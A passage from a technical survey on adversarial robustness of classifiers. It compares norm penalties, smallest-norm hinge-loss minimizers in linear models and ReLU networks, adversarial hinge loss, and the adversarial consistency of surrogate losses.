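In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on data of this kind, with 1,000 training points and 8,000 coordinates. They minimized the logistic loss plus λ‖w‖² on worst-case inputs, allowing each coordinate to change by up to 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the direction of the solution approaches that of the shortest w with a score margin of at least 1 at every perturbed training input. This w is also the smallest-norm minimizer of the hinge loss on those inputs, so the result is directly relevant to the proposal of E and Wojtowytsch.

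Donhauser and colleagues measured the robust error, the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed perturbation. They allowed only perturbations that leave the first coordinate unchanged, so the true label stays the same. Reducing λ far below the value at which the classifier got every perturbed training input right substantially increased both the robust error and the ordinary error. Stopping gradient descent early helped in the same way as a larger λ.

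The labels had no noise, but the training perturbations could have acted like noise, since they can move about 8% of the training points across the true boundary. Donhauser and colleagues repeated the experiment with training perturbations that leave the first coordinate unchanged, and the effect remained. They also derived formulas for the limit of many points and coordinates, which predict the same advantage for a positive λ. Even flipping some training labels reduced the unpenalized classifier's robust error, because it could no longer fit all the training data, but a well-tuned λ reduced it more.

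Their explanation is based on how the classifier spreads its weights. As in the 784-pixel example, small changes to many coordinates add up. If w has length 1 and is spread evenly over 8,000 coordinates, changes of 0.1 can move the score by 8.9, while a typical score is about 1. Concentrating the weight on few coordinates is much safer. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that a larger λ favors concentrated weights because it makes the average score margin matter more than the smallest one, and their simulations fit the conjecture.

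This failure seems to come from penalizing the wrong norm rather than from small norms in general, since the penalty was Euclidean and the perturbations were not. When Donhauser and colleagues trained and tested with Euclidean perturbations instead, a positive λ brought almost no benefit. It also brought none after ordinary training, but that comparison is not very informative because the robust error was already at its maximum whenever the coordinates outnumbered the training points. In both cases the smallest-norm classifier had a large robust error that tuning λ did not fix.

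### Does the matching norm do better?

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) later compared the norms directly in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. They calculated the robust error of linear classifiers trained on worst-case inputs, using the best λ for each penalty. Under per-coordinate perturbations, the sum-of-absolute-values penalty gave lower robust error than the Euclidean one when data were scarce and perturbations large. With as many training points as coordinates, the best penalty shifted smoothly from the Euclidean norm to the sum of absolute values as perturbations grew, and an intermediate norm was best for some perturbation sizes.

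*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which one training procedure led to a small Euclidean norm and others to a small sum norm. Without perturbations, accuracy dropped by a similar amount from training to test data for all of them. But with per-coordinate perturbations and few training points, the drop in robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller for the procedures that led to a small sum norm.

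But the matching norm is not always the most robust choice. Tsilivis and colleagues also derived bounds on the robust error that depend on how many coordinates the true rule uses and how many are nonzero in a typical input. For per-coordinate perturbations, the bounds are lower for the sum norm if the rule uses few coordinates and the inputs are dense, as in the data of Donhauser and colleagues. They are lower for the Euclidean norm if the rule uses many coordinates and the inputs are sparse, and in some of their simulations of this case the sum norm had no advantage. So the best norm depends on the true rule and the inputs as well as the perturbation, and the rule's structure is usually unknown.

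### Noise, and the limits of finite data

The 2021 paper by Donhauser and colleagues also covers regression and gives a formula for the size of the effect without noise. Under Euclidean perturbations of size 0.4, with twice as many coordinates as training points, the worst-case squared error is 0.766 for the smallest-norm exact fit and 0.746 with the best λ. With eight times as many coordinates as training points, the errors are 1.09 and just under 1.00. Always predicting zero would have an error of 1, so the best penalty in that case has shrunk the weights almost to zero.

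Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, call this effect mild and argue that noise causes the serious damage. Without noise, the smallest-norm exact fit in linear regression is a projection of the true weights onto the directions of the training inputs, so it is never longer than the true weights, which limits how far a perturbation can move its predictions. With enough noise in the training targets, the weights must grow to fit it. They prove that the error under attack can grow without limit even under conditions where the ordinary error vanishes as the sample grows. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar divergence for smallest-norm fits among smooth curved functions.

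*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* proves that with noisy targets, every exact fit, whatever its norm, does worse under attack than the best method that is free to miss some targets. For small perturbations of size r in d dimensions, the extra error grows like n·r^d, so it increases with the number of training points n. These results are for squared error and don't carry over directly to the hinge loss, which requires only a score margin of 1, not an exact value. But a classifier with zero hinge loss must also fit any wrong labels, with the dangers described earlier. Setting λ above the threshold λ' lets the classifier leave some of them unfitted.

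Even with clean labels and the right norm, some vulnerability remains. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, split the learned w into a part along the true weights and a part w⊥ perpendicular to them. A Euclidean perturbation of size ε can flip the prediction at x without changing the true score exactly when ε‖w⊥‖ is at least |w·x|. Penalizing the dual norm helps by keeping w⊥ small. But unless the true weights have special structure, such as being sparse, even the best possible estimate from finite data has a nonzero w⊥. In their calculations for inputs with d coordinates and length about 1, flipping half the predictions this way takes a perturbation of length about 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000.

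## Neural networks: which norm protects the input margin

For a linear classifier, the length of w is both the size of the weights and the Lipschitz constant of the score. A shorter w makes the score flatter, so at zero hinge loss the boundary lies farther from the data. In a neural network, the size of the weights and the steepness of the score can differ widely, so the minimizer of smallest norm can depend on which norm is used. The Lipschitz constant, the Barron norm and the parameter norm protect the input margin to very different degrees.

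### The smallest Lipschitz constant

A score with zero hinge loss and Lipschitz constant L has an input margin of at least 1/L. If the classes are a distance δ apart, L must be at least 2/δ. The distance-based score of E and Wojtowytsch, which assigns each input to the nearer class, attains this minimum. Every minimizer with the smallest Lipschitz constant therefore has a margin of at least δ/2, which is the best possible guarantee.

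This settles the question in principle for boundaries of any shape and any norm on the inputs. But the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary trained network is unknown, although some networks are designed to have a fixed one. The distance-based score is not a practical substitute, because computing it requires comparing each input with the whole training set. Training requires a quantity that can be computed from the weights.

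### The Barron norm

E and Wojtowytsch propose such a quantity for two-layer networks. The score of a two-layer network is

h(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where σ(z) = max(0, z) is the ReLU function and m is the number of neurons. The Barron norm of h is the smallest possible value of the sum of |aⱼ|(‖wⱼ‖ + |bⱼ|) over all networks that compute h, including infinitely wide ones. Taking the smallest value matters because two neurons that cancel each other would raise the sum without changing the score.

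The slope of a ReLU is at most 1, so a single neuron can change the score by at most |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ per unit of change in the input. Adding these bounds over all neurons shows that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most its Barron norm. If Q is the smallest Barron norm of any classifier with zero hinge loss, the classifier that attains it has a Lipschitz constant of at most Q, so its input margin is at least 1/Q at every data point.

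The norm of wⱼ in this definition is the dual of the norm on inputs. E and Wojtowytsch usually measure inputs by their largest absolute value and weights by the sum of absolute values. In that case, 1/Q limits how far each coordinate may move.

### How large Q can be

The guarantee is useful only if Q is not much larger than 2/δ. In the simplest case, a slab of width δ separates the classes, with the first coordinate x₁ above δ/2 in one class and below −δ/2 in the other. E and Wojtowytsch give the bound Q ≤ 2/δ, based on the score x₁/δ, but that score is only ½ at the edge of the slab, so it does not reach zero loss. The score −1 + (2/δ)σ(x₁ + δ/2) reaches zero loss and has norm 2/δ + 2. For δ = 0.1, this guarantees a margin of 1/22, or about 0.045, compared with the best possible margin of 0.05.

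In another of their examples, one class lies on a sphere of radius R and the other on a concentric sphere of radius R − δ. A score that depends only on the distance from the center can separate them with a slope of 2/δ and a boundary halfway between the spheres. But a two-layer network can compute that distance only by combining neurons whose weight vectors point in every direction, which in d dimensions requires a norm of about √(2πd). The bound on Q therefore grows like √d/δ. For d = 784, R = 1 and δ = 0.5, the halfway score has a Barron norm of about 284. Its guaranteed margin is 0.0035, compared with an actual margin of 0.25.

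A large Barron norm therefore weakens the guarantee without proving that the boundary is close to the data. For some data, the guarantee becomes useless. E and Wojtowytsch prove that a two-layer network can separate any two classes that lie in a bounded region at a positive distance from each other, but their bound on Q grows like ((R + δ)/δ)^d. They also show that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable.

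Their example is a grid of points with spacing δ that fills the cube from −1 to 1 in every coordinate. The grid has n = ((2 + δ)/δ)^d points, and for at least one way of labeling them, they find

Q ≥ √n = ((2 + δ)/δ)^(d/2).

The proof considers random labels. If a norm of Q were enough for every labeling, then functions of norm Q, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, could match any random labels with an average agreement of 1. But the best average agreement such functions can reach is about Q/√n, so Q must be at least √n. When inputs are measured by their largest absolute coordinate, E and Wojtowytsch's estimate of this agreement is larger by a factor of 2√log(2d + 2), which lowers the bound on Q by the same factor.

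Even so, the bound is high. With ten coordinates and δ = 0.5, the grid has almost ten million points, and some labeling requires a Q of at least about 890, so the guaranteed margin is about 0.001 or less. The classifier with the smallest Lipschitz constant, however, has a margin of 0.25 for every labeling of the same grid.

Arbitrary labels on a grid are a worst case, and E and Wojtowytsch don't expect exponential growth when a problem has low-dimensional structure. But nobody knows in advance whether a particular set of images is more like the slab or the grid.

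### What penalized training achieves

E and Wojtowytsch also analyze training that minimizes the average hinge loss plus λ times the Barron-type sum. For m neurons and n training points, with every coordinate between −R and R and R ≥ 1, they set λ = R/√m.

The argument starts from an ideal score with zero loss and norm Q. Some network with m neurons has norm at most Q and differs from the ideal score by at most QR/√m on average over the training points. Since λ = R/√m, this network's hinge loss and penalty are each at most λQ. The trained network minimizes the sum of loss and penalty, so its sum is at most 2λQ. Its training loss is therefore at most 2QR/√m, and its norm is at most 2Q.

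A standard bound for functions of limited norm then extends the result to new inputs, adding terms that shrink like Q/√n and grow only with the square root of log d. (The theorem's formula has no factor Q in one of these terms, but the proof seems to require it.) The expected hinge loss on new inputs is thus of order QR(1/√m + 1/√n). The error rate is no higher than this expected loss, because every misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1.

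The theorem concerns accuracy, but the norm bound also gives a robustness guarantee. The share of new inputs with a hinge loss above ½ is at most twice the expected loss. All other inputs have a score margin of at least ½, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 2Q, so they lie at least 1/(4Q) from the boundary. If the expected loss is 0.01, this holds for at least 98% of new inputs. A larger Q reduces the guaranteed distance and also requires more data, because both m and n must be much larger than Q² for the expected loss to be that small.

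This connection is lost when the Barron condition applies to something other than the score. García and Petersen assume that functions of limited Barron norm describe the boundary itself. For networks with three hidden layers trained on the hinge loss, they derive an error rate of about n^(−γ/(2+γ)), where a large γ means that few inputs lie near the true boundary. The exponent does not depend on the number of coordinates. But their networks approximate a function that jumps at the boundary, so the scores can be very steep, and the result does not guarantee an input margin for the trained network.

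### From the Barron norm to weight decay

In practice, people rarely penalize the Barron norm and instead use weight decay, which penalizes the squared parameter norm, the sum of all the squared weights. For two-layer networks, the two penalties are closely related. The squares in one neuron add up to a² + ‖w‖² + b², which is at least 2|a|√(‖w‖² + b²), with equality when |a| = √(‖w‖² + b²). Any neuron can reach this balance without changing the score if its inner weights are multiplied by some factor and a is divided by the same factor.

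So minimizing half the squared parameter norm amounts to minimizing the sum of |aⱼ|√(‖wⱼ‖² + bⱼ²), which is within a factor of √2 of the Euclidean version of the Barron norm. Let P be half the smallest squared parameter norm that gives zero hinge loss. P is at most Q. The network that attains P has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most P, so its Euclidean input margin is at least 1/P.

The hinge minimizer with the smallest parameter norm minimizes ½‖θ‖², where θ is the list of all weights, subject to a score margin of at least 1 at every training point. As *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes, this is equivalent to maximizing the smallest score margin relative to the size of the weights. Researchers call this the maximum-margin problem in parameter space. Its solution also maximizes the input margin for linear classifiers, but not necessarily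 for networks.

The problem is not convex for networks, so proofs usually deal with its stationary points, also called KKT points. These networks satisfy the constraints and a set of first-order conditions that any solution must meet. One condition is that θ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the training scores, with nonzero weight only on points whose score margin is exactly 1. The papers below study stationary points because training on the logistic loss leads towards them. The smallest-norm hinge minimizer is also a stationary point, so any theorem about all stationary points applies to it.

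### A small norm and a boundary close to the data

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example in which a network with a smaller norm has a much smaller margin. The training set has d points in d dimensions, each on its own axis at distance √d from the origin. Half are labeled +1 and half −1. For d = 10,000, each point is 100 from the origin and any two points are about 141 apart, so the best possible input margin is about 71.

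Vardi and colleagues compare two networks that each have one neuron per training point. In the first, every neuron has a negative constant, so its output stays at zero until the input is halfway to its training point. In the second, the inner weights are half as large and there are no constants. A third network, with a single neuron for each class, has an even smaller norm. Its score is σ(the sum of the positive points' coordinates, divided by √d) minus the same expression for the negative points. All three networks give every training point a score of exactly 1 or −1, matching its label, so they have zero hinge loss.

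| Network | Sum of \|a\|(‖w‖ + \|b\|) | Smallest change that brings a score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with constants | 10,200 | 50 |
| One neuron per point, no constants | 100 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class, no constants | 1.41 | 1 |

The last network has the smallest Barron norm possible with zero loss on these data, but its margin is the smallest of the three. The guarantee 1/Q, about 0.71 here, is true and nearly tight, but it is about a hundred times smaller than the best possible margin.

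In the first network, the constants keep all the other neurons well below their thresholds, so a small change to a training point affects only that point's own neuron. Without constants, the other neurons sit exactly at their thresholds. Moving the point slightly along the axes of all 5,000 points of the other class then switches on all of their neurons, and their tiny contributions add up. Constants protect against this, but using them greatly increases the norm.

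Vardi and colleagues prove something similar for every stationary point of the smallest-norm problem when the training points are nearly orthogonal. They assume m points of length √d in d dimensions, whose pairwise inner products are at most p in absolute value, with m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). Each class must contain at least a fraction c of the points. Then a single vector z, of length at most a constant times √(d/m)/c, can make the network misclassify every training point. Subtracting z from any positive point changes its score from 1 to −1 or less, and adding z to any negative point changes its score from −1 to 1 or more.

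A robust network exists for the same data. If all pairwise inner products are at most d/2, a network with one neuron per point keeps every label under any change to an input of length up to √d/8. If the number of points is proportional to d and their pairwise inner products stay bounded, the length of the perturbation z stays bounded as d grows. If the points have random directions, the theorem applies to about √d/log d of them, and the length of z grows like d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

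The vector z is a multiple of the sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label. The proof first shows that every training point has a score margin of exactly 1. By the stationarity conditions, each neuron's weights are a combination of training points. Subtracting z from the network's input can only lower the inputs to neurons with positive output weights, and it raises the inputs to neurons with negative output weights. Some of the neurons with negative output weights may start below their thresholds, so the first part of the subtraction brings them up to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the score by at least 2.

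In linear classifiers, the smallest norm gives the training points the widest margin. The theorem also concerns the training points, so it contradicts the most direct analogy with the linear case. It assumes that these points are nearly orthogonal, so the training set must be small compared with d. A corollary relaxes this by requiring the assumptions to hold only for the points with a score margin of exactly 1, and the conclusion then applies to those points.

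Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with many more points than the theorem allows. They trained networks on random points with random labels in d = 100 to 1,000 dimensions, using up to d^1.5 points (about 31,600 for d = 1,000). At least 92% of the points ended up within 10% of the smallest score margin, and one perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predicted labels of all these points. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. They minimized the exponential loss until it fell below 10⁻³⁰, to get close to a stationary point, so the experiments test the norm problem more than ordinary training.

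### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the problem persists when the labels follow a true rule instead of being random. The data form k clusters, each with one label. The cluster centers have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and the inputs scatter around them with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. The training set can be much larger than d, as long as it contains examples of every cluster.

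They prove that every stationary point of the smallest-norm problem then classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but that a small perturbation can change its classification of almost all of them. The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of the cluster centers, each multiplied by its label. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/k) if both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters. A network with one neuron per cluster, again with a negative constant in each neuron, withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

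A linear classifier explains the factor √k. If w is the sum of the labeled centers divided by d, the score at each center is close to its label and the length of w is about √(k/d), so the boundary is about √(d/k) from the centers. This distance shrinks as k grows because the score is sensitive to changes along all k centers' directions. The robust network responds only to the nearby cluster. Frei and colleagues show that stationary ReLU networks, although nonlinear, are also sensitive to all the centers.

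The same linear score also gives a lower bound on the margin of the smallest-norm minimizer. Two ReLU neurons can compute the score with a Barron norm of about 2√(k/d), which guarantees the smallest-norm network a margin of roughly ½√(d/k). This bound and the theorem of Frei and colleagues together determine the margin up to a constant factor. The smallest-norm network is therefore "non-robust" in the sense that its margin is about √k times smaller than that of the best available network. This gap grows from modest with a handful of clusters to severe with hundreds.

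The assumptions are also demanding in practice. For exactly orthogonal centers and a standard deviation of 1/√d, they allow two clusters when d is 784 and nine when d is 3,072. With a standard deviation of 1, d must be about 1.4 million to allow even two clusters.

Frei and colleagues point out that the nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, is robust on tightly clustered data of this kind. The distance-based score from the start of this section assigns labels the same way. So among networks with zero hinge loss on these clusters, minimizing the Lipschitz constant gives a margin of order √d, while minimizing the parameter norm gives one of order √(d/k).

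### Does a larger network help?

The result of Frei and colleagues holds for networks of any width, so adding neurons does not fix the small margin. Having too few parameters can be a separate obstacle. Under Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's "law of robustness", a network with p parameters that fits n noisy targets, with inputs of length about 1 in d dimensions, has a Lipschitz constant of at least √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms and under assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. About n parameters are generally enough to fit the targets, but keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded requires about nd, or some 47 million for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. The law does not carry over directly to the hinge loss, because it applies to networks that fit noisy targets with an error below the noise level. Zero hinge loss on clean labels can require far fewer parameters. If a slab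 of width δ separates the classes, a linear score with only d weights can reach zero hinge loss with a Lipschitz constant of 2/δ, however many training points there are.

### Changing the neurons instead of the norm

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, respond to these results by changing the activation function. They replace the ReLU output σ(w·x) with

σ(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

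For p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron that points only roughly towards an input therefore contributes much less.

The data consist of K clusters with orthogonal centers of length 1, so the best possible margin at the centers is √2/2, or about 0.71. One classifier has a single ReLU neuron per class, pointing in the average direction of that class's clusters. A change slightly longer than 1/√K can fool it. Another classifier has one neuron per cluster and p of at least 2, and it withstands changes of length up to nearly 0.71. With 100 clusters, these limits are about 0.1 and 0.71. Both classifiers do well on clean inputs if the clusters are tight enough.

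A short calculation connects this to the smallest norm. Suppose a class has 50 clusters and the training points are their centers. A neuron in the average direction has a cosine of 1/√50 with each center, so it needs a product |a|‖w‖ of 50^(p/2) to give every center a score of 1. With one neuron per cluster, each product is 1 and they sum to 50.

| p | One averaged neuron | 50 separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
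| 1 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 354 | 50 |

With ordinary ReLU neurons, averaging gives a smaller norm than using separate neurons, so the smallest-norm classifier is the fragile one. For p ≥ 3, separate neurons give the smaller norm, and no network of this type can reach zero loss on the centers with a lower one, so the smallest-norm hinge minimizer is the robust classifier. Minimizing the same parameter norm therefore gives a margin of 0.1 or 0.71, depending on the activation function.

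In 2024 Min and Vidal conjectured, but did not prove, that training finds these classifiers when the initial weights are very small. They did prove part of the mechanism by showing that early in training the neurons turn towards the average direction for p = 1 but not for p of 3 or more. In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the trained networks came close to the predicted classifiers.

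*Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that gradient descent makes the neurons of two-layer ReLU networks average the cluster centers, which leaves the networks vulnerable to small perturbations. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that training with the polynomial activation, without adversarial examples, finds a classifier as robust as any can be on such clusters. Their proof is for gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

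The evidence from real images is encouraging but harder to interpret. In 2024 Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, a task in which each digit forms a natural cluster. As p increased, the networks became more robust to small changes in every pixel and slightly more accurate on clean images. But the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the theory does not explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suspect that the hidden layer keeps more distinct patterns apart when p is large. They trained with cross-entropy and did not test the new activation with the hinge loss.

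For some data, ordinary ReLU neurons with the smallest parameter norm also give the best margin. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study two points on a line, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1. Each class has only one point, so there are no clusters to average. Their network has two ReLU neurons with outer weights fixed at +1 and −1. They prove that the smallest-norm problem has only one stationary point, the score σ(½x + ½) − σ(½ − ½x). Its boundary is at 0, midway between the two points, which gives the largest possible margin.

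Even here, they find that reaching this boundary takes a very long time. Under gradient descent on the exponential loss, the gap between the margin and its best value shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps, for almost every starting point that already classifies both points correctly. The boundary's distance from 0 is a fraction. Its numerator approaches a constant determined by the initial weights, and its denominator grows like ln t. In about 10% of their successful simulations, that constant was at least 1, so the denominator would have to reach at least about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position.

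## The hinge loss taken at the worst nearby point

Choosing the minimizer of smallest norm keeps the hinge loss as it is and adds a rule for picking among its minimizers. Adversarial training changes the loss instead, by evaluating each training example at the worst input within a chosen distance ε. The adversarial hinge loss of an example x with label y is the largest value of

max(0, 1 − y·h(x + r))

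over all perturbations r of size at most ε. Any norm can measure the size of r, and setting ε = 0 gives back the ordinary hinge loss.

### The closed form for linear classifiers

For a linear score w·x + b, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. A perturbation r changes the score margin by y(w·r), and by the definition of the dual norm, the largest possible drop is ε‖w‖. (In this section ‖w‖ means the dual norm of w unless the text says otherwise.) The hinge loss never falls when the score margin falls, so the worst r is the one that causes this drop, and the adversarial hinge loss is

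max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖).

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives the worst perturbation for every norm. This perturbation depends on the label but not on x. For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (1, 1), with label +1. The score is 2, so the ordinary hinge loss is zero. If each coordinate may change by up to 0.5, the score can drop by 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5, and the adversarial hinge loss is 2.5. If the perturbation may instead have Euclidean length up to 0.5, the score can drop by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the adversarial hinge loss is 1.5.

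The adversarial loss is zero when y(w·x + b) is at least 1 + ε‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ shows that x then lies at least ε + 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. Scaling up the weights shrinks 1/‖w‖ toward zero but does not change ε, so zero loss now requires an input margin greater than ε.

The term ε‖w‖ also limits weights in directions where the data do not vary. Take the earlier points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with weights (k, km). The ordinary hinge loss can be zero for every m. The adversarial loss, with Euclidean perturbations, is zero only if k(1 − ε√(1 + m²)) ≥ 1. For ε = 0.5, this is possible only if |m| is below about 1.73. Gradient steps on the ordinary loss never change the second weight, because both points have a second coordinate of zero. The term ε‖w‖ does depend on that weight, so adversarial training shrinks it as long as some point has a positive loss.

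### The separators that remain

Suppose a linear boundary separates the data with a smallest input margin m > ε. If we scale its weights so that ‖w‖ is at least 1/(m − ε), every score margin is at least m‖w‖ ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖, and the adversarial loss is zero. Every separator with a margin above ε is therefore still the boundary of some minimizer.

Suppose the training points are at −1 and +1 and the score is k(x − t). The smallest margin is then 1 − |t|, and the loss is zero when k(1 − |t| − ε) ≥ 1.

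| ε | Boundaries t that allow zero loss | Smallest k for t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | between −1 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | between −0.1 and 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | between −0.01 and 0.01 | 100 |

The set shrinks to the maximum-margin boundary only as ε approaches the largest possible margin, which is 1 here, and the weights must then grow without limit. If ε is above 1, the average loss is at least 1 + k(ε − 1), so the minimum is at k = 0, where the classifier ignores its input. The largest possible margin is usually unknown before training, and choosing a small ε to avoid exceeding it leaves much of the boundary's position undetermined.

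If the data are separable and the norm being minimized is the one in the adversarial loss, the smallest-norm minimizer of that loss has the maximum-margin boundary for every ε below the largest margin. For a boundary with margin m, the smallest weights with zero adversarial loss have norm ‖w‖ = 1/(m − ε), which is lowest when m is largest. The smallest-norm minimizer of the ordinary hinge loss already has the maximum-margin boundary, so adversarial training does not change the boundary in this case.

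### A regularized support vector machine as a robust problem

The closed form has the norm inside the maximum, next to each point's score. A support vector machine adds its norm penalty outside, once for the whole training set. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, identified the attack that corresponds to the outside penalty. Their attacker may move all the training points, but the sizes of the moves must add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the data, the total hinge loss after the worst such attack is exactly

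total hinge loss before the attack + c‖w‖

for every w and b. Minimizing the penalized loss is then the same problem as minimizing the worst-case loss. The penalty here is a norm and not its square, but Xu and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent up to a change in the coefficient.

The proof matches an upper bound with a lower bound. Moving a point by a distance s raises its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖, so an attack with total budget c adds at most c‖w‖. The attacker can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified point. That point's loss is already positive, so each unit of movement in the worst direction adds the full ‖w‖. If the data are not separable, such a point exists for every w and b.

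On separable data there may be no such point. With points at −1 and +1, the score 3x and c = 0.5, the attacker can reduce a score margin from 3 to 1.5, which leaves the hinge loss at zero, while the penalty is 1.5. The penalized loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the two problems can have different solutions. The worst-case loss is zero for every separator with an input margin above c once its weights are large enough, because even moving one point by the full c leaves its score margin at 1 or more. Adding a small norm penalty selects the maximum-margin separator from these. So the equivalence does not explain the maximum-margin property, which concerns separable data. Xu and colleagues also point out that some feature maps, such as that of the Gaussian kernel, make every training set separable, so the penalized loss is only an upper bound there too.

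The shared budget also differs from the usual threat, in which an attacker sends adversarial examples to a finished classifier and can move every input by the full ε. With 1,000 training points and c = 1, an attacker who spreads the shared budget evenly can move each point by only 0.001. Xu and colleagues consider independent budgets for each point too conservative, because the smallest such set that contains theirs allows a total movement of 1,000 in this example. That objection is fair if the disturbance is noise, but less so if each input has its own attacker. They also suggest choosing the norm based on how the data vary, for instance by splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

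### Does a lower adversarial loss mean fewer adversarial errors?

Adversarial error is another name for the robust error of the earlier sections. If an allowed perturbation makes the classifier misclassify an input, the score margin at the perturbed input is zero or negative, so the adversarial hinge loss is at least 1. The adversarial error is therefore at most the average adversarial hinge loss, and it goes to zero if the loss does. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves a bound of this kind for many losses when the best possible adversarial error is zero, as it is when the classes lie more than 2ε apart.

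If the classes are closer together or overlap, the lowest possible loss is positive, and approaching it need not bring the error to its own minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed, in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, call a loss adversarially consistent if it avoids this problem on every distribution. Precisely, whenever a sequence of score functions brings the average adversarial loss towards its lowest value, the adversarial error must also approach its lowest value. Write φ(s) for the loss at score margin s. Under mild assumptions on φ, they prove that the loss is adversarially consistent exactly when

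the lowest value of ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) over all s is less than φ(0).

The left side is the expected loss at an input whose two labels are equally likely. The condition requires some nonzero score to have a lower expected loss there than a score of zero.

For the hinge loss, φ(0) = 1. If s is between −1 and 1, the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is ½(1 − s) + ½(1 + s) = 1. If |s| is above 1, one term is zero and the other is ½(1 + |s|), which is more than 1. The lowest average is 1, the same as φ(0), so the hinge loss fails. Every other convex loss also fails, because this average is at least φ(0) for any convex φ.

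A counterexample that Frank and Niles-Weed adapt from earlier work shows that the adversarial hinge loss can approach its minimum while the adversarial error does not. Inputs are spread evenly over a ball, both labels are equally likely everywhere, and ε is large enough to move any input to any other. The score is 1/n at the center of the ball and −1/n elsewhere. The attacker can always reach a score of the wrong sign, so the adversarial error is 1, whereas a constant prediction has an error of ½. But changing the sign of a score close to zero barely changes the loss, so the adversarial hinge loss is 1 + 1/n, which approaches its lowest possible value of 1 as n grows.

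The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − s/ρ)) for some ρ > 0, passes the test because at s = ρ the average is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½, which is below φ(0) = 1. This loss is a hinge capped at 1, and its best scores are always at least ρ away from zero. But the cap makes the loss flat for every negative score margin, so an input that the classifier gets wrong at the worst point contributes nothing to the gradient.

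### How often the inconsistency matters

The counterexample is extreme, since no classifier can do better than guessing on it. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that if the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss like the hinge is consistent for a distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is unique "up to degeneracy". Two classifiers with the lowest adversarial error count as the same if every classifier that matches them wherever they agree also has the lowest adversarial error.

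When two equally likely classes on the number line have normal distributions with the same variance, the best classifier is unique exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. With a larger ε, the attacker can move every input by half that distance towards the other class, which makes the two classes indistinguishable. Always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are then both optimal, and they are not the same up to degeneracy. For two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances, the best classifier is unique for every ε. But Frank cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails for every positive ε, although the best ordinary classifier is unique. Finding general conditions for uniqueness remains an open problem, and the methods for checking it work mostly in one dimension.

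Frank's 2025 paper also bounds how fast the adversarial error falls as the adversarial hinge loss approaches its minimum. Suppose that after the best possible attack, the probability of the label +1 at each input still differs from ½ by at least α. Then the error's excess over its minimum is at most about 1.3/α times the loss's excess over its minimum. In one of Frank's examples, two intervals lie at least 2ε apart and the more likely label has probability ¾ in each, so α is ¼ and the factor is about 5.2.

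These results allow any score function. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) considers restricted classes, including linear models and networks with one hidden layer. For most classes used in practice, no convex adversarial loss gives a useful bound on the adversarial error that holds for all distributions, while the ρ-margin loss does.

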